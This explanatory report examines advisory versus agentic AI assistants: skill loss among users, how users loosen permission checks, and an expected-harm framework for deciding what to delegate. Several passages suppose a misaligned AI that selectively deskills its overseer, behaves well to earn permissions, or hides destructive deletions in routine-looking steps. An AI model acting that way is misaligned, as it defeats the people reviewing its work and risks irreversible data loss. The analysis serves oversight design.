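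After each problem, some randomly chosen participants also saw a note on how much of the work they had handed over and what that meant for their practice. The note roughly halved their odds of requesting an answer and improved their scores in the final test. Other participants earned ten points for solving a problem with only guidance or no help, but one point if they asked for the answer. They used the assistant less overall, but requested answers almost as often and did no better in the test.

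People were randomly assigned to see the note, so this is better evidence than Liu's table that handing over the work does harm. It still isn't conclusive, because the note also included an instruction to monitor how well they understood the problems, which might have helped even if they had requested just as many answers. And people who saw the note did only about as well as those who had never had the AI.

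An engineer's AI assistant can give her an answer, such as "delete these 14 files", or a hint, such as "check whether a newer copy of each backup exists". Both are decision support, so limiting an AI to advice doesn't by itself determine how much practice its user gets. An engineer whose disk is filling up will usually want the answer.

### Learning something for the first time

Most adults in the fraction experiments had learned the skill at school. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, studied people who had never learned the skill being tested. They gave 52 programmers two tasks that required an unfamiliar Python library, Trio, which lets a program do several things at once. Half had access to an AI assistant that could write all the code. Afterwards, everyone took a quiz without AI.

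The programmers with AI averaged 50 per cent and the others 67. Those with AI finished about two minutes sooner, but the difference wasn't significant. According to Anthropic, which supported the research and sells coding assistants, the gap in scores was largest on questions about debugging, or finding and explaining errors in code. Shen and Tamkin think the programmers without AI learned more because they ran into errors and had to resolve them alone.

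They also watched recordings of every session and identified six ways of using the AI. People who handed over all the coding finished fastest and scored 39 per cent. People who repeatedly asked the AI to fix their errors took longest and scored 24 per cent. But one group let the AI write the code, then questioned it until they understood the result, and scored 86 per cent. Asking for a complete answer may therefore do little harm if the person then studies it. This conclusion is tentative because the groups averaged only about four people each and participants had chosen their own methods.

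A logic-puzzle experiment shows a milder effect. Wu, Belem and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, had 124 people arrange six objects in the order implied by five clues. In the middle part of the session, some could give up a few points to have a simulated AI, which was always right, reveal the position of one object.

Almost everyone got better at the puzzles. Between the first part and the last, people with no AI gained 1.95 correct placements a minute, while people with cheap AI help gained 1.32, though this difference was only weakly significant. At the end, all groups were equally accurate, but the cheap-help group took about 112 seconds per puzzle, compared with 92 for the no-AI group. The engineer could usually accept a 20-second delay, though an air traffic controller might not be able to.

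The share of time people spent working on a puzzle before asking for help weakly predicted how much they improved, but the number of times they asked did not. As with Liu's hint-seekers, this association may not be causal, because people who enjoy puzzles may both improve faster and wait longer before asking.

Advice can also help beginners build skill. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) found that doctors who had trained with AI polyp detection did better in their later colonoscopies than doctors who had trained without it. The study looked back at the records of only six doctors, so differences in talent could explain the result. But a benefit from the training is plausible, because a beginner can immediately examine what the AI has boxed and learn what polyps look like, whereas a block of working code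 doesn't show a programmer which mistakes the AI avoided.

### Minutes, months and years

Nearly all the randomised evidence concerns the first hour. Liu and colleagues tested people immediately after taking the AI away and say they don't know whether the effect would last even a few hours. With repeated use, the effect could accumulate, or people could adapt.

Google Maps was Karnofsky's model of a safe tool, and satellite navigation has been in use long enough for researchers to study its long-term effects. Margondai and colleagues cite a study in which habitual users had worse spatial memory and a steeper decline in it over three years. *The enrichment paradox* reports a strong negative correlation (−0.68) between use and spatial memory in that study. However, people whose sense of direction is failing have more reason to use satellite navigation, so the correlation may not mean that using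 it harms memory.

Margondai and colleagues also cite contrary evidence from two reviews, of 79 and 54 classroom studies, which found that calculators improved students' operational and problem-solving skills. Unlike a calculator, though, an AI assistant can also decide what to calculate. Margondai and colleagues say the hypothesis that this difference makes AI more harmful has limited support so far.

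### What a reviewer has to be able to do

Nobody needs to preserve every skill that AI replaces. Shen and Tamkin argue that remembering a programming language's exact syntax will matter less as AI writes more code. Overseeing that code depends more on reading it, finding errors, and understanding the underlying principles. On the server, the engineer can safely forget the command that deletes a folder, as long as she can still tell whether a backup is the only copy.

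Pilots who notice a fault don't always cross-check their instruments or work out the cause. Casner and colleagues disabled the alerting system and secretly introduced three instrument faults. The pilots said that something was wrong in all but one case. But when their own altimeter gave false readings, only 11 of the 16 visibly compared it with the other altimeters in the cockpit, which were correct. The other five all strayed from their assigned altitude. With a faulty heading indicator, only nine worked out what the problem was. The alerting system normally advises pilots and leaves the response to them, but long use of it hadn't kept all of them in the habit of cross-checking. Without a comparison group, however, the study can't show how many would have cross-checked if they had never used the system.

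Similarly, most of the people who missed silent defects in their coding agent's work did some checking, but many never checked anything relevant. Knowing where to look seems to be the skill reviewers most need, and people learn much of it by doing the work and seeing what goes wrong.

People who can no longer do a task may still be able to check it if there is a simple test. An engineer who could no longer design a backup system could still test one by restoring a file and opening it. Without such a test, people might keep their skills by following the AI's work closely. The pilots' results give this idea some support. Pilots whose minds had wandered from the flight more often during the session made more navigation errors, and Casner and colleagues suspect that such pilots had stopped following what the computer was doing. But distractible pilots might make more errors even without years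 of automation, and the researchers question whether people can learn to concentrate on a system that seldom fails.

None of these experiments measured how months of taking AI advice affect a person's catch rate. They tested whether people could solve fraction problems or find polyps on their own, which isn't quite the same as noticing that someone else's solution is wrong. The debugging questions in the Trio quiz come closest, and the programmers with AI fell furthest behind the others on those questions. A direct test would randomly assign engineers to work with or without an advisory assistant for six months, then ask both groups to review the same plans, some containing hidden errors.

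The evidence applies to misaligned AI better than most automation research does, because an adviser could leave the engineer out of practice whether it was honest or scheming. A scheming adviser could also choose which skills she lost, giving her hints about log files but finished answers about backups, until she could no longer judge the proposals that mattered to its goals. She might not notice, just as the students who had practised with unrestricted GPT-4 didn't realise that their exam performance had suffered.

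## Does an advisory arrangement stay advisory?

An engineer who can no longer judge a backup has one more reason to let the assistant handle backups by itself. Once her company allows that, the protection of keeping the assistant advisory is gone. How long advisory arrangements last depends on what companies gain by loosening them and whether anything stops companies from doing so.

### Why tools tend to become agents

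The best-known argument that advisory arrangements won't last is Gwern's *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016), a reply to Karnofsky's tool AI proposal. Gwern predicts that agents will displace tools because agents are more useful and because being able to act makes an AI better at learning.

The usefulness argument starts from Karnofsky's own example. People who ask Google Maps for a route want to arrive, and many would gladly skip the driving too. A person who has to approve or carry out each step also limits how fast the whole process can run. Gwern applies Amdahl's law, a rule from computing about the gain from speeding up only part of a process:

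largest possible speed-up = 1 ÷ share of the time taken by the part that stays the same

If human oversight takes up half the time spent on each of a trading program's decisions, improving the program can at most double the speed of those decisions.

The pressure to remove the human therefore grows as the AI improves. Suppose the assistant takes nine minutes to plan a clean-up and the engineer takes one minute to check it. Removing her would save a tenth of the time. If a new model plans the clean-up in 54 seconds, her check takes up more than half of the total time, and removing her would more than double the speed. The check still takes one minute and the customer records are as valuable as before, but removing her is now the obvious way to save time.

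Gwern's example of a completed shift is "advanced chess", in which people play with the help of programs. Grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later, players let the program propose moves and picked among them. By about 2007, human mistakes were increasingly deciding games, some as trivial as a wrong click, and people now mostly prepare openings. Chess players could see this happening because every game has a clear result, whereas a company may not find out for years whether its engineer's checks were worth the time.

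The learning argument is that an AI that can act can also choose what to learn from and test its ideas. AlphaGo, a program that mastered Go, first learned to predict the moves of human players. It then went from professional to superhuman level by playing against itself. Gwern adds a short proof that an agent can always match a tool, since it can choose to only give answers. The proof assumes that the agent has learned when not to act, which people worried about misalignment doubt.

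This argument has held up well for training. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) attributes recent gains in coding and mathematics to reinforcement learning. But the argument doesn't show that a company has to let the finished model act. A model that plays Go against itself or chooses its own training examples affects nothing outside the developer's computers, and a company can deny delete permission to a model trained this way. The argument is more of a problem for Scientist AI, whose designers want to avoid reinforcement learning altogether.

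Companies have mostly moved in the direction Gwern predicted. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, explains that users want agents, so building them makes business sense. Eric Drexler (2019), whose argument is on Gwern's reading list, instead expected narrow tools to win economically despite the advantages of agents. The shift was still uneven in February 2026, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*.

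### What aviation and medicine have held on to

Gwern accepts that regulation and the fear of rare disasters "may slow or stop the adoption of Agent AIs", though the pressure to adopt them will remain. Aviation and medicine suggest that rules can hold for a long time. Regulators still require two pilots on large airliners, decades after autopilots became able to do most of the flying.

Gwern doubts that this makes flying safer, because human error now causes most airline accidents. That figure counts the accidents pilots cause but leaves out the ones they prevent, so it can't show whether Gwern is right.

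Aviation is a weaker precedent for advisory AI than it first appears, because regulators let automation do much of the flying and navigating, though they kept trained people in the cockpit with the authority to take over. The Boeing 747 pilots' navigation errors suggest that even this limited delegation can erode skills.

Medicine comes closer. The AI used in colonoscopy only advises, and American law gives software makers a reason to keep some products advisory. Both fields also license their professionals and regulate much of their equipment. But at an ordinary company, an engineer tired of copying commands may not need anyone's permission to let the assistant run them.

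### How users loosen control

Coding agents provide the best record of what people do when no regulator is involved. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined how people used Claude Code before auto mode. New users let Claude run without approving individual actions in about 20 per cent of sessions, while people who had used it for around 750 sessions did so in over 40 per cent.

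In the longest-running sessions, the time Claude worked before stopping also rose, from under 25 minutes to over 45 in three months. The rise was smooth across model releases, so Anthropic concluded that better models were not the only cause.

Some of the change in these figures may have causes other than growing carelessness. Claude Code required manual approval by default at the time, so everyone started at the strict end, and Anthropic notes that some users may have been adjusting the product to suit themselves. People who like to delegate may also be more likely to reach 750 sessions.

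Experienced users interrupted Claude in about 9 per cent of its work steps, compared with about 5 per cent for new users. If experienced users had stopped paying attention, they should have interrupted less. Anthropic's explanation, as The Decoder reports it, is that new users approve each step beforehand and so rarely need to stop Claude midway, while experienced users let it run and step in when something goes wrong.

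This is real supervision, but it gives less protection against mistakes that can't be undone. An engineer who sees the agent taking a poor approach to a program can stop it and lose a few minutes' work. If it deletes the only copy of some records, she will probably see the command only after it has run. The figures also don't show why people interrupted. They may have noticed a danger, changed their minds, or given Claude harder jobs that went wrong more often. We therefore can't use a rising interruption rate to work out what share of mistakes people catch.

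A larger study, Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), suggests that people give up some decisions much more readily than others. It covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions between October 2025 and April 2026. A model classified who had made the decisions in each session. On average, people made about 70 per cent of the decisions about what to do but only 20 per cent of the decisions about how to do it. This fits the finding that users reject many more plans than commands.

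Experts delegated more than novices. An expert's instruction typically led to 12 actions, compared with five for a novice's. Experts' sessions also succeeded more often, so some of their delegation probably reflects clear instructions and well-founded trust.

Even the decisions that people keep for themselves may be less independent than they look. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026) reports a randomised trial in which professional analysts chose, 86 per cent of the time, whichever option their agent had been assigned to favour.

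By the summer, many users had made their looser control permanent. Anthropic reports that in June 2026, 49.5 per cent of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a standing rule that let some shell commands run without a prompt. The share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. Many of these rules were very broad:

- 5 per cent allowed any shell command at all.
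- Another 43 per cent allowed any command run through a language such as Python, which is nearly the same thing, because a Python program can do almost anything.

Anthropic doesn't make clear whether these are percentages of all active users or only of those with a rule. In the first case, almost everyone who wrote a rule gave up nearly all control over commands. In the second, about a quarter of all users did.

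A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks off, and 62 per cent of users had at some point skipped the checks entirely or clicked "don't ask again" on a shell command. Someone who has used such an option once may not always work that way. But a user can set a standing rule with one decision, perhaps while approving harmless commands, and it still applies months later when the agent is working on something important.

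Then, in August, the developer changed the arrangement by making auto mode the default on several plans. Users who had never chosen a permission setting received a notice and were then asked to approve actions much less often. This was probably safer for the many people who had already turned the prompts off. Anthropic says the software company Gusto adopted auto mode because permission fatigue was pushing its engineers towards skipping the checks altogether. Users who reviewed actions carefully lost some control unless they changed the setting back.

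All these users started with an agent that could already act, so the figures show how users loosen approval gates, not how often companies give a read-only assistant the power to delete. Granting that power may be harder because someone often has to create a new account or credential, whereas the button that turns off a prompt is in the prompt itself. Granting it also leaves a clearer record of who agreed to the change.

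Anthropic describes the shift towards autonomy as a "steady accumulation of trust". This is a sensible way to extend permissions if the concern is honest mistakes, because an assistant that has handled 750 sessions well will probably handle the next one well. But a misaligned AI that understood the pattern could behave well for 750 sessions to get the permissions, and its good record would then be weak evidence of how it would use them. None of these studies tested for that.

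### Jobs too long to review step by step

Even a careful user will find it harder to keep step-by-step control as agents take on longer jobs. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tracks the length of tasks AI can complete with a measure called the time horizon. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, from METR, defines this as the time a human expert would need for a task that an AI is predicted to complete at a given success rate, usually 50%. In March 2025 the longest horizon was about an hour. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reported horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and found that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months.

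A 27-hour job would take a person more than three working days, but agents are typically several times faster on the tasks they complete. Suppose an agent finishes such a job in five hours and takes 500 actions. In the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, people needed about 33 seconds to review a request even with the best prompt. At that rate, the engineer would spend more than four and a half hours reviewing all 500 actions, and the job would take almost twice as long. Anthropic's testers were catching only one dangerous command in twenty by their 50th prompt, and the engineer would reach that point with nine-tenths of the job still to go.

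If she reviewed everything in ten minutes instead, she would have just over a second for each action. But if the assistant could only give advice, she would have to carry out the 500 actions as well as read them. Longer tasks therefore make decision support even harder to sustain than an approval gate.

Time horizons probably exaggerate how much of this work companies can delegate today. A model with a 27-hour horizon fails about half of tasks that long, which is a good reason to check its work. METR's tasks are also self-contained and have clear criteria for success, and METR has found that agents do worse on messier tasks. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares estimates based on METR's measure with data from real work inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80 per cent success rate, the estimates were 33 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times Google's.

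The growth rate of METR's time horizons is more certain than their length. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty about how long people take to do the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version, but a plausible systematic error in the human times could make the horizons wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Even if the agent's longest job were only a third as long, the engineer would have well over a hundred actions to read.

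The pressure to delegate should be greatest where people can judge the result without reading the steps. Coding is an example, because automatic tests can show whether a program works. Companies have less reason to delegate work that requires judgement, because models remain weaker at it. Newsroom America reports that when METR asked models to design new tests of AI, METR's staff found none of the designs useful.

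Many ordinary jobs include some work that is easy to check and some that isn't. When an AI assistant cleans up a company's servers, a program can instantly check whether the clean-up freed 80 gigabytes, but it can't easily check whether the company still has every record it will need. If the company decides how much to delegate by looking only at the part it can measure, the clean-up will seem much safer to hand over than it is.

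### When the law treats advice as a decision

Courts and regulators have also dealt with advice that people routinely follow. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates how likely people are to make their payments and passes the score to lenders. EU data protection law restricts decisions about people that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly serious effects. SCHUFA argued that it made no decisions because the lenders made them.

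In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the Court of Justice of the European Union rejected this defence, ruling that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. According to the legal blog Verfassungsblog (2023), nobody disputed that SCHUFA produced its scores automatically, or that refusing credit was the kind of decision the law covers. The difficult question was whether a score could be a decision at all. The court relied on how lenders behaved. A poor score led to refusal "in almost all cases", according to the passage quoted in Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors*.

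The ruling brings such scores under a rule that allows automated decisions only in certain cases, such as when the person consents, and that usually gives people a right to contest the result and have a human review it. It also means that an adviser's legal position can depend on how its customers use its scores. The same score might count as advice at a bank that investigates each application and as an automated decision at one that doesn't.

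How often people follow advice is a crude measure of whether they think for themselves. Suppose two loan officers each follow 95 per cent of the scores they are given. One overrules a score when she finds a mistake in the applicant's file, while the other overrules a few at random to look independent. The bank could tell them apart only by measuring how often each catches wrong scores, for example by planting some. The 97 per cent approval rate for Claude Code's prompts is crude in the same way, because it doesn't show how often users catch the prompts they should reject.

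Article 14 of the EU AI Act, passed in 2024, deals with the problem at the design stage. Developers of "high-risk" systems, which include many used for hiring and credit, must build them so that people can oversee them effectively, override them and stop them. The people overseeing a system must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, particularly when the system provides recommendations for human decisions.

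Awareness of automation bias may not help much, since teaching Skitka's students about it only partly helped. For systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features, the Act also generally requires two qualified people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. Two people who check separately may do better than Skitka's two-person crews, who shared the same task.

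The Act originally applied these duties to most high-risk systems from August 2026. EU lawmakers have moved to postpone that date to December 2027, or to August 2028 for AI built into products such as medical devices.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a test that comes closer to checking whether a person can judge advice independently. A 2016 law exempts some decision-support software for health professionals from regulation as a medical device, and FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency applies the exemption. Among other conditions, the software must let professionals "independently review the basis" for its recommendations, so that they don't rely primarily on those recommendations. Companies can still sell software that fails the test, but the FDA regulates it as a device.

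The FDA now more clearly allows exempt software to give a single recommendation instead of a list of options, according to Hardian Health's *The FDA’s 2026 Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Guidance Update*. The agency will also consider how automated the software is and how urgent the decision is, the National Law Review reports. A doctor with thirty seconds to act may not have time to review the recommendation, however clear the software's explanation is. According to Covington's *5 key takeaways from FDA's revised clinical decision support (CDS) software guidance* (2026), the agency hasn't yet settled which decisions count as "time-critical".

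If a similar test applied to servers, the recommendation "Delete these 14 files" would fail. A recommendation that also listed the newer copy of each file might pass, unless the disk was about to fill up.

The American test depends on what the software is meant to make possible, while the European court looked at what lenders did with the score. The difference matters because people often don't check even when they can, as with the radiologists reading mammograms. The FDA's exemption doesn't cover software that analyses medical images, but doctors could just as easily skip the explanation attached to a drug recommendation.

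A misaligned adviser could also exploit the FDA's wording, because the professional reviews the basis "that such software presents". If the assistant wrote the list of newer copies, the engineer could study every line and still be relying on the assistant.

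## Choosing task by task

A company doesn't have to make the same choice for all of its assistant's work. It could let the assistant clear old log files unattended and still leave every decision about backups to the engineer. The research on catch rates, takeovers and skills suggests six questions to ask about each task, and the answers can differ a lot even between two jobs on the same server:

| Question | Clearing old logs | Deleting old backups |
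|---|---|---|
| Can people undo the action? | Yes, if the assistant moves the files to a holding folder | No |
| Would people notice a failure? | Usually within days | Perhaps only when a customer asks for the records |
| Is there time to respond? | Yes, until the holding folder is emptied | Only before the deletion |
| Can the engineer judge the proposal without the AI? | Yes, though it is seldom worth her time | Yes, by restoring the backup |
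| How many proposals will she see? | Thousands a year | About twenty a year |
| How reliable is this model at this task? | The company can soon find out | It has too few cases to tell |

Being able to undo an action helps only if someone notices the mistake in time. If the company opens a payroll file once a year, a thirty-day holding folder gives little protection, because nobody will notice the file is missing until it has been permanently deleted. The holding period should be longer than the longest gap between uses.

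Whether the assistant should act alone or leave the decision to a person can depend on how much time there is. The company loses little by waiting for the engineer if there is a week to spare. But if the disk will fill up in ten minutes, she may not see the message in time, so the company could authorise the assistant in advance to take one harmless action, such as clearing a cache, and leave everything else to her.

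Her review adds most to an automated check if she can judge the proposal without the AI, for example by restoring the backup.

Reliability is hardest to establish for rare tasks, because the company needs a record of the assistant's decisions on the task itself. General test scores don't help much. A model's cheating rate on cybersecurity tests, for instance, is a poor predictor of how often it would misjudge a backup. If the assistant makes 10,000 decisions about logs and none is harmful, the company can be 95 per cent confident that the true rate of harmful decisions is below about 1 in 3,300. After 20 harmless decisions about backups, the true rate could still be as high as 14 per cent.

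The company also has to decide what counts as harmful. Turan had a language model label 125 agent actions in the role of three different reviewers. It labeled 45 of them safe as the cautious reviewer and 87 safe as the pragmatic one. Real people might agree more, but without a written standard, a company can't measure the model's error rate or the engineer's catch rate.

### Comparing expected harm

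A simple formula combines most of these answers:

expected harm = number of proposals × share that are harmful × share not caught × damage from each

The table compares two arrangements. In one, the assistant only recommends, and the engineer decides and acts. In the other, the assistant acts, and an automated check reviews its actions. All the numbers are invented for illustration.

| | Moving old logs | Deleting old backups |
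|---|---|---|
| Proposals a year | 10,000 | 20 |
| Share that are harmful | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 |
| Damage from each | $50 | $500,000 |
| Share the engineer misses | 80% | 10% |
| Share the check misses | 20% | 50% |
| **Expected harm if the engineer decides** | **$400** | **$10,000** |
| **Expected harm if the check decides** | **$100** | **$50,000** |
| Cost of the engineer's time | $10,000 | $2,000 |

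The engineer misses most of the harmful log proposals because she reviews about 40 proposals each working day and spends only $1 of her time on each. She catches a much larger share of the harmful backup proposals because she restores each backup and inspects its contents, which costs $100 each time. The check misses half of the harmful backup deletions because it has no access to the files' contents.

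With these numbers, the company should delegate the logs and keep the assistant advisory on backups. Counting her time, the engineer costs $10,400 a year on logs, compared with $100 for the check, ignoring its running costs and false alarms. On backups, she costs $12,000 and the check costs $50,000.

To find where the choice flips, compare the two reviewers on a single proposal. The engineer is worth her extra cost if:

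share harmful × (her catch rate − the check's catch rate) × damage > cost of her review

For one backup, the left side is 0.01 × (0.9 − 0.5) × $500,000, or $2,000, and her review costs $100. Changing any one of these numbers far enough would make delegation the better choice:

- The damage from a mistake falls below $25,000.
- The share of harmful proposals falls below 1 in 2,000.
- The engineer's catch rate falls below 52 per cent.

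The main concern is her catch rate, since people in most of the experiments caught fewer than half of the bad proposals. If she only reads the assistant's list and catches 20 per cent, keeping the AI advisory is worse than letting it act under the check. For logs, the left side is negative because she catches fewer mistakes than the check does, so even a much larger loss per mistake wouldn't justify using her instead.

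The number of proposals doesn't appear in this comparison, but it still matters because a person who reviews too many may catch fewer.

The company can also change the task. Suppose it moves old backups to cheap archive storage for two years before deleting them, which reduces the damage from a typical mistake to $5,000. The check's expected harm falls from $50,000 to $500, less than the cost of the engineer's time. Delegation is then the better choice, although neither the model nor the check has improved.

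With these numbers, the company would lose irreplaceable records about once in ten years under the check and once in fifty under the engineer. If a single loss would bankrupt it, the company should give that loss more weight in the average than $500,000. The formula assumes that reviewers are equally likely to catch small and large harms. Suppose that nine of ten harmful deletions would each cost $1,000 and the tenth would cost $500,000. A reviewer who stops only the nine smaller ones catches 90 per cent of the harmful deletions but prevents less than 2 per cent of the damage.

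The answer can also depend heavily on how bad a company considers each kind of mistake. Turan treated letting through the most dangerous kind of action as 50 times as bad as asking a person about a safe one. At that ratio, and with a reviewer who never tires, the best policy was to ask about almost everything. He chose the ratio himself and acknowledges that a smaller one would give a different result.

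### When the AI can change the numbers

A misaligned AI could influence every term in the formula. It could flood the engineer with proposals, or behave well until it had something to gain. It could lower her catch rate by choosing harmful actions that look routine. It could also increase the damage, for instance by deleting newer copies in harmless-looking steps until an old backup was the only one left.

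This makes past performance a poor basis for estimating the risk. A company worried about misalignment should also ask how much damage the assistant could do if it tried, which depends largely on its permissions.

Suppose the assistant that clears the logs uses an account that can also delete the backups and the live database, together worth $20 million. Suppose too that each year there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that it destroys them all and the check fails to stop it. Nobody can estimate that chance with much confidence, but even a chance this small adds $20,000 a year to the expected harm. Delegating the logs would then cost about $20,100, compared with $10,400 for leaving them to the engineer. Limiting the account to the log folder would remove most of the extra risk and make delegation the better choice again.

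### Deciding before seeing the advice

The choice may depend on the engineer's catch rate, which developers and employers could try to raise. Mitchell and colleagues list more than twenty measures for doing so, including some they propose themselves. The evidence for these measures is uneven.

One of the better-tested designs is the "cognitive forcing function", which makes people think before they accept the AI's answer. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, showed 199 people pictures of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with something similar in flavour. A simulated AI picked the right ingredient three-quarters of the time. Some people saw its suggestion and an explanation immediately. Others had to make their own choice first, wait for the suggestion or ask to see it.

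| | Right ingredient, all questions | Right ingredient, when the AI was wrong | Followed the AI when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 42% | 49% | – |
| Suggestion and explanation | 56% | 8% | 64% |
| Cognitive forcing | 57% | 27% | 48% |

Forcing people to think recovered less than half of the accuracy they had lost to the wrong suggestions. The gain of 19 percentage points on the quarter of questions where the AI was wrong should have raised overall accuracy by nearly five points, but it rose by only one, probably because people used the correct suggestions slightly less. Forcing people to think is therefore worthwhile for deleting backups, where wrongly saying yes does far more harm than wrongly saying no, but not for moving logs.

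People rated the forcing designs as more complex, and those who liked a design more tended to do worse with it when the AI was wrong. A company that chooses its review screen by user satisfaction could end up with less careful reviewers. On the harder measure, which required finding both the right ingredient and its best replacement, forcing significantly helped only people who enjoy demanding thinking. Even they succeeded only 11 per cent of the time when the AI was wrong.

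Withholding part of the AI's explanation may have a similar effect. *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* tested this with 264 people looking for the shortest path through a network and 210 people correcting short texts. Partial explanations reduced their reliance on wrong suggestions. The assistant could likewise tell the engineer where newer copies of the backups should be and leave her to look.

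### Reviewing plans

Reviewing plans may be a better use of people's attention than reviewing single commands, but people can accept a plan just because it sounds sensible. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026) tested ways to prevent this with 214 people who used AI for writing tasks. Before judging the AI's draft, one group answered questions about the assumptions behind its plan, and another considered what would happen if a key step changed. A third group did both, and a control group did neither.

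Asking about assumptions reduced overreliance the most, without adding to mental effort. Asking about both assumptions and changing a step may have been no better, or even worse. Yet users found the question about changing a step more helpful, which is another reason not to choose these measures by popularity.

The question about assumptions would also suit the engineer, although running a server is very different from writing a document. If she asks what a plan to delete the old backups assumes, she may realise that it depends on a newer copy of each one existing, which she can check. Skitka's students, by contrast, did no better when the word "Verify" appeared beside every instruction, perhaps because it didn't specify what to check.

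Approving a plan protects the user only if the agent follows it. Mitchell and colleagues suggest comparing an agent's summary of its work with the raw log of its actions. They also recommend letting an agent finish a batch of related work and then showing the user all the changes together. That could work well for edits to a program, but the review would come too late for permanent deletions.

### Planted errors, rotation and practice

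A company can test its reviewers by planting errors in the agent's output and counting how many they catch, much as Anthropic did with its testers. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that a reviewer who misses an error could then take a break, switch tasks or get retraining. They report no trial showing that these steps improve later reviews.

Even measuring the catch rate takes many planted errors. If the engineer catches 14 of 20, her true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from 46 to 88 per cent. If the company planted 20 bad deletions a year among the 20 real deletions she reviews, half of what she saw would be fake, which would probably make her more suspicious than usual. Planted errors therefore work best for frequent tasks, or when a company can pool results from many reviewers. They also test only the kinds of mistake someone thought to plant, and the assistant must not be able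 to recognise the planted errors.

Mitchell and colleagues warn that this kind of monitoring is workplace surveillance and that employers might use the results to judge performance. An engineer who loses her bonus for missing planted errors might start refusing anything unfamiliar, which would raise her catch rate without improving her judgement.

Rotation means moving people between tasks, or between working with AI and without it, before they become tired or too dependent. The fall in catch rates during Anthropic's experiment makes the idea plausible, but Mitchell and colleagues report no trial of rotation either. In this case, a replacement may not know which customers' records were never copied to the new system, but rotating two engineers who both know the backups would avoid that problem.

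Mitchell and colleagues also recommend that people regularly do the underlying work without AI. The 747 pilots' navigation errors suggest why this matters, but nobody has shown how much practice a reviewer needs or how much practice raises her catch rate. The formula can at least help estimate when practice is worth its cost. Suppose that restoring backups by hand for half a day each month costs $3,000 a year and raises the engineer's catch rate on backups from 80 to 90 per cent. The higher catch rate would prevent $10,000 of expected harm a year. On logs, raising her catch rate from 20 to 90 per cent would prevent only $350 a year.

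They also recommend that the person who approves an AI's work should not benefit from approving it. If the engineer's manager rewards her for freeing disk space, someone else should decide about the backups.

### Utah's prescribing pilot

Utah is testing a way to move from human approval to autonomy in stages. In October 2026, Nolla Health began a one-year pilot in which an AI issues initial prescriptions for acne. According to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026), the AI can prescribe only topical treatments, and only to adults whose acne is not severe. It uses facial images and structured clinical data to choose from a set of preapproved treatments.

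The pilot starts with an approval gate and moves to delegated autonomy. For the first 100 patients, a physician must approve each prescription before the patient receives it. For the next 500, the AI prescribes by itself and a physician reviews its decisions daily. After that, physicians review a sample every week.

The task is reasonable to delegate. A patient will usually notice if a cream irritates her skin and can stop using it, and a day's delay in catching the mistake will seldom matter much. The fixed list of treatments also limits the damage a mistaken or misaligned AI could do.

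The early reviews should detect common errors. If physicians find no serious errors in the first 100 prescriptions, the true rate of serious errors is probably below 3 per cent. If they find none in the next 500, it is probably below 0.6 per cent. Both figures assume that physicians would recognise every error, but a physician who sees the AI's choice first may tend to agree with it. A stronger test would have physicians write their own prescriptions for some patients before seeing the AI's.

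Nolla says clinicians agreed with more than 96 per cent of the system's recommendations in real cases. At that rate, they would disagree with fewer than 20 out of 500. Some disagreements might reflect dangerous mistakes, and others might be a matter of taste. To interpret the figure, the state would need to know how often two clinicians agree when neither has seen the AI's answer.

Rare errors are harder to find when physicians review only a sample of prescriptions. Suppose the AI issues 1,000 prescriptions, five of them harmful, and physicians review a random 100. There is a 59 per cent chance that they see none of the harmful ones. If the AI became less reliable after the daily reviews ended, people might not notice for weeks.

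A physician who reviews every prescription could still miss some problems. If the physician sees only the photographs and answers that the AI was given, the physician won't learn of an allergy the patient forgot to mention. Reviewing prescriptions also can't show whether patients got better, so someone has to follow up with them.

The reviewers' independence matters too. Nolla's chief medical adviser is on the physician team overseeing the pilot. *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, 2026) makes Nolla responsible for monitoring but lets it share data with state-vetted outside auditors. It also bars Nolla from disclaiming liability for harm caused by the AI's outputs, which gives the company a reason to look for mistakes.

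Utah's earlier pilot shows how a task can seem more routine than it is. Since January 2026, the company Doctronic has used AI in the pilot to renew prescriptions for chronic conditions such as diabetes and high blood pressure. In April, the state's Medical Licensing Board strongly recommended in a letter that the state suspend the pilot, according to Hooper Lundy's *Utah Medical Board Challenges State’s Regulatory Sandbox Program*. Eleven of the board's 14 members signed the letter, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026).

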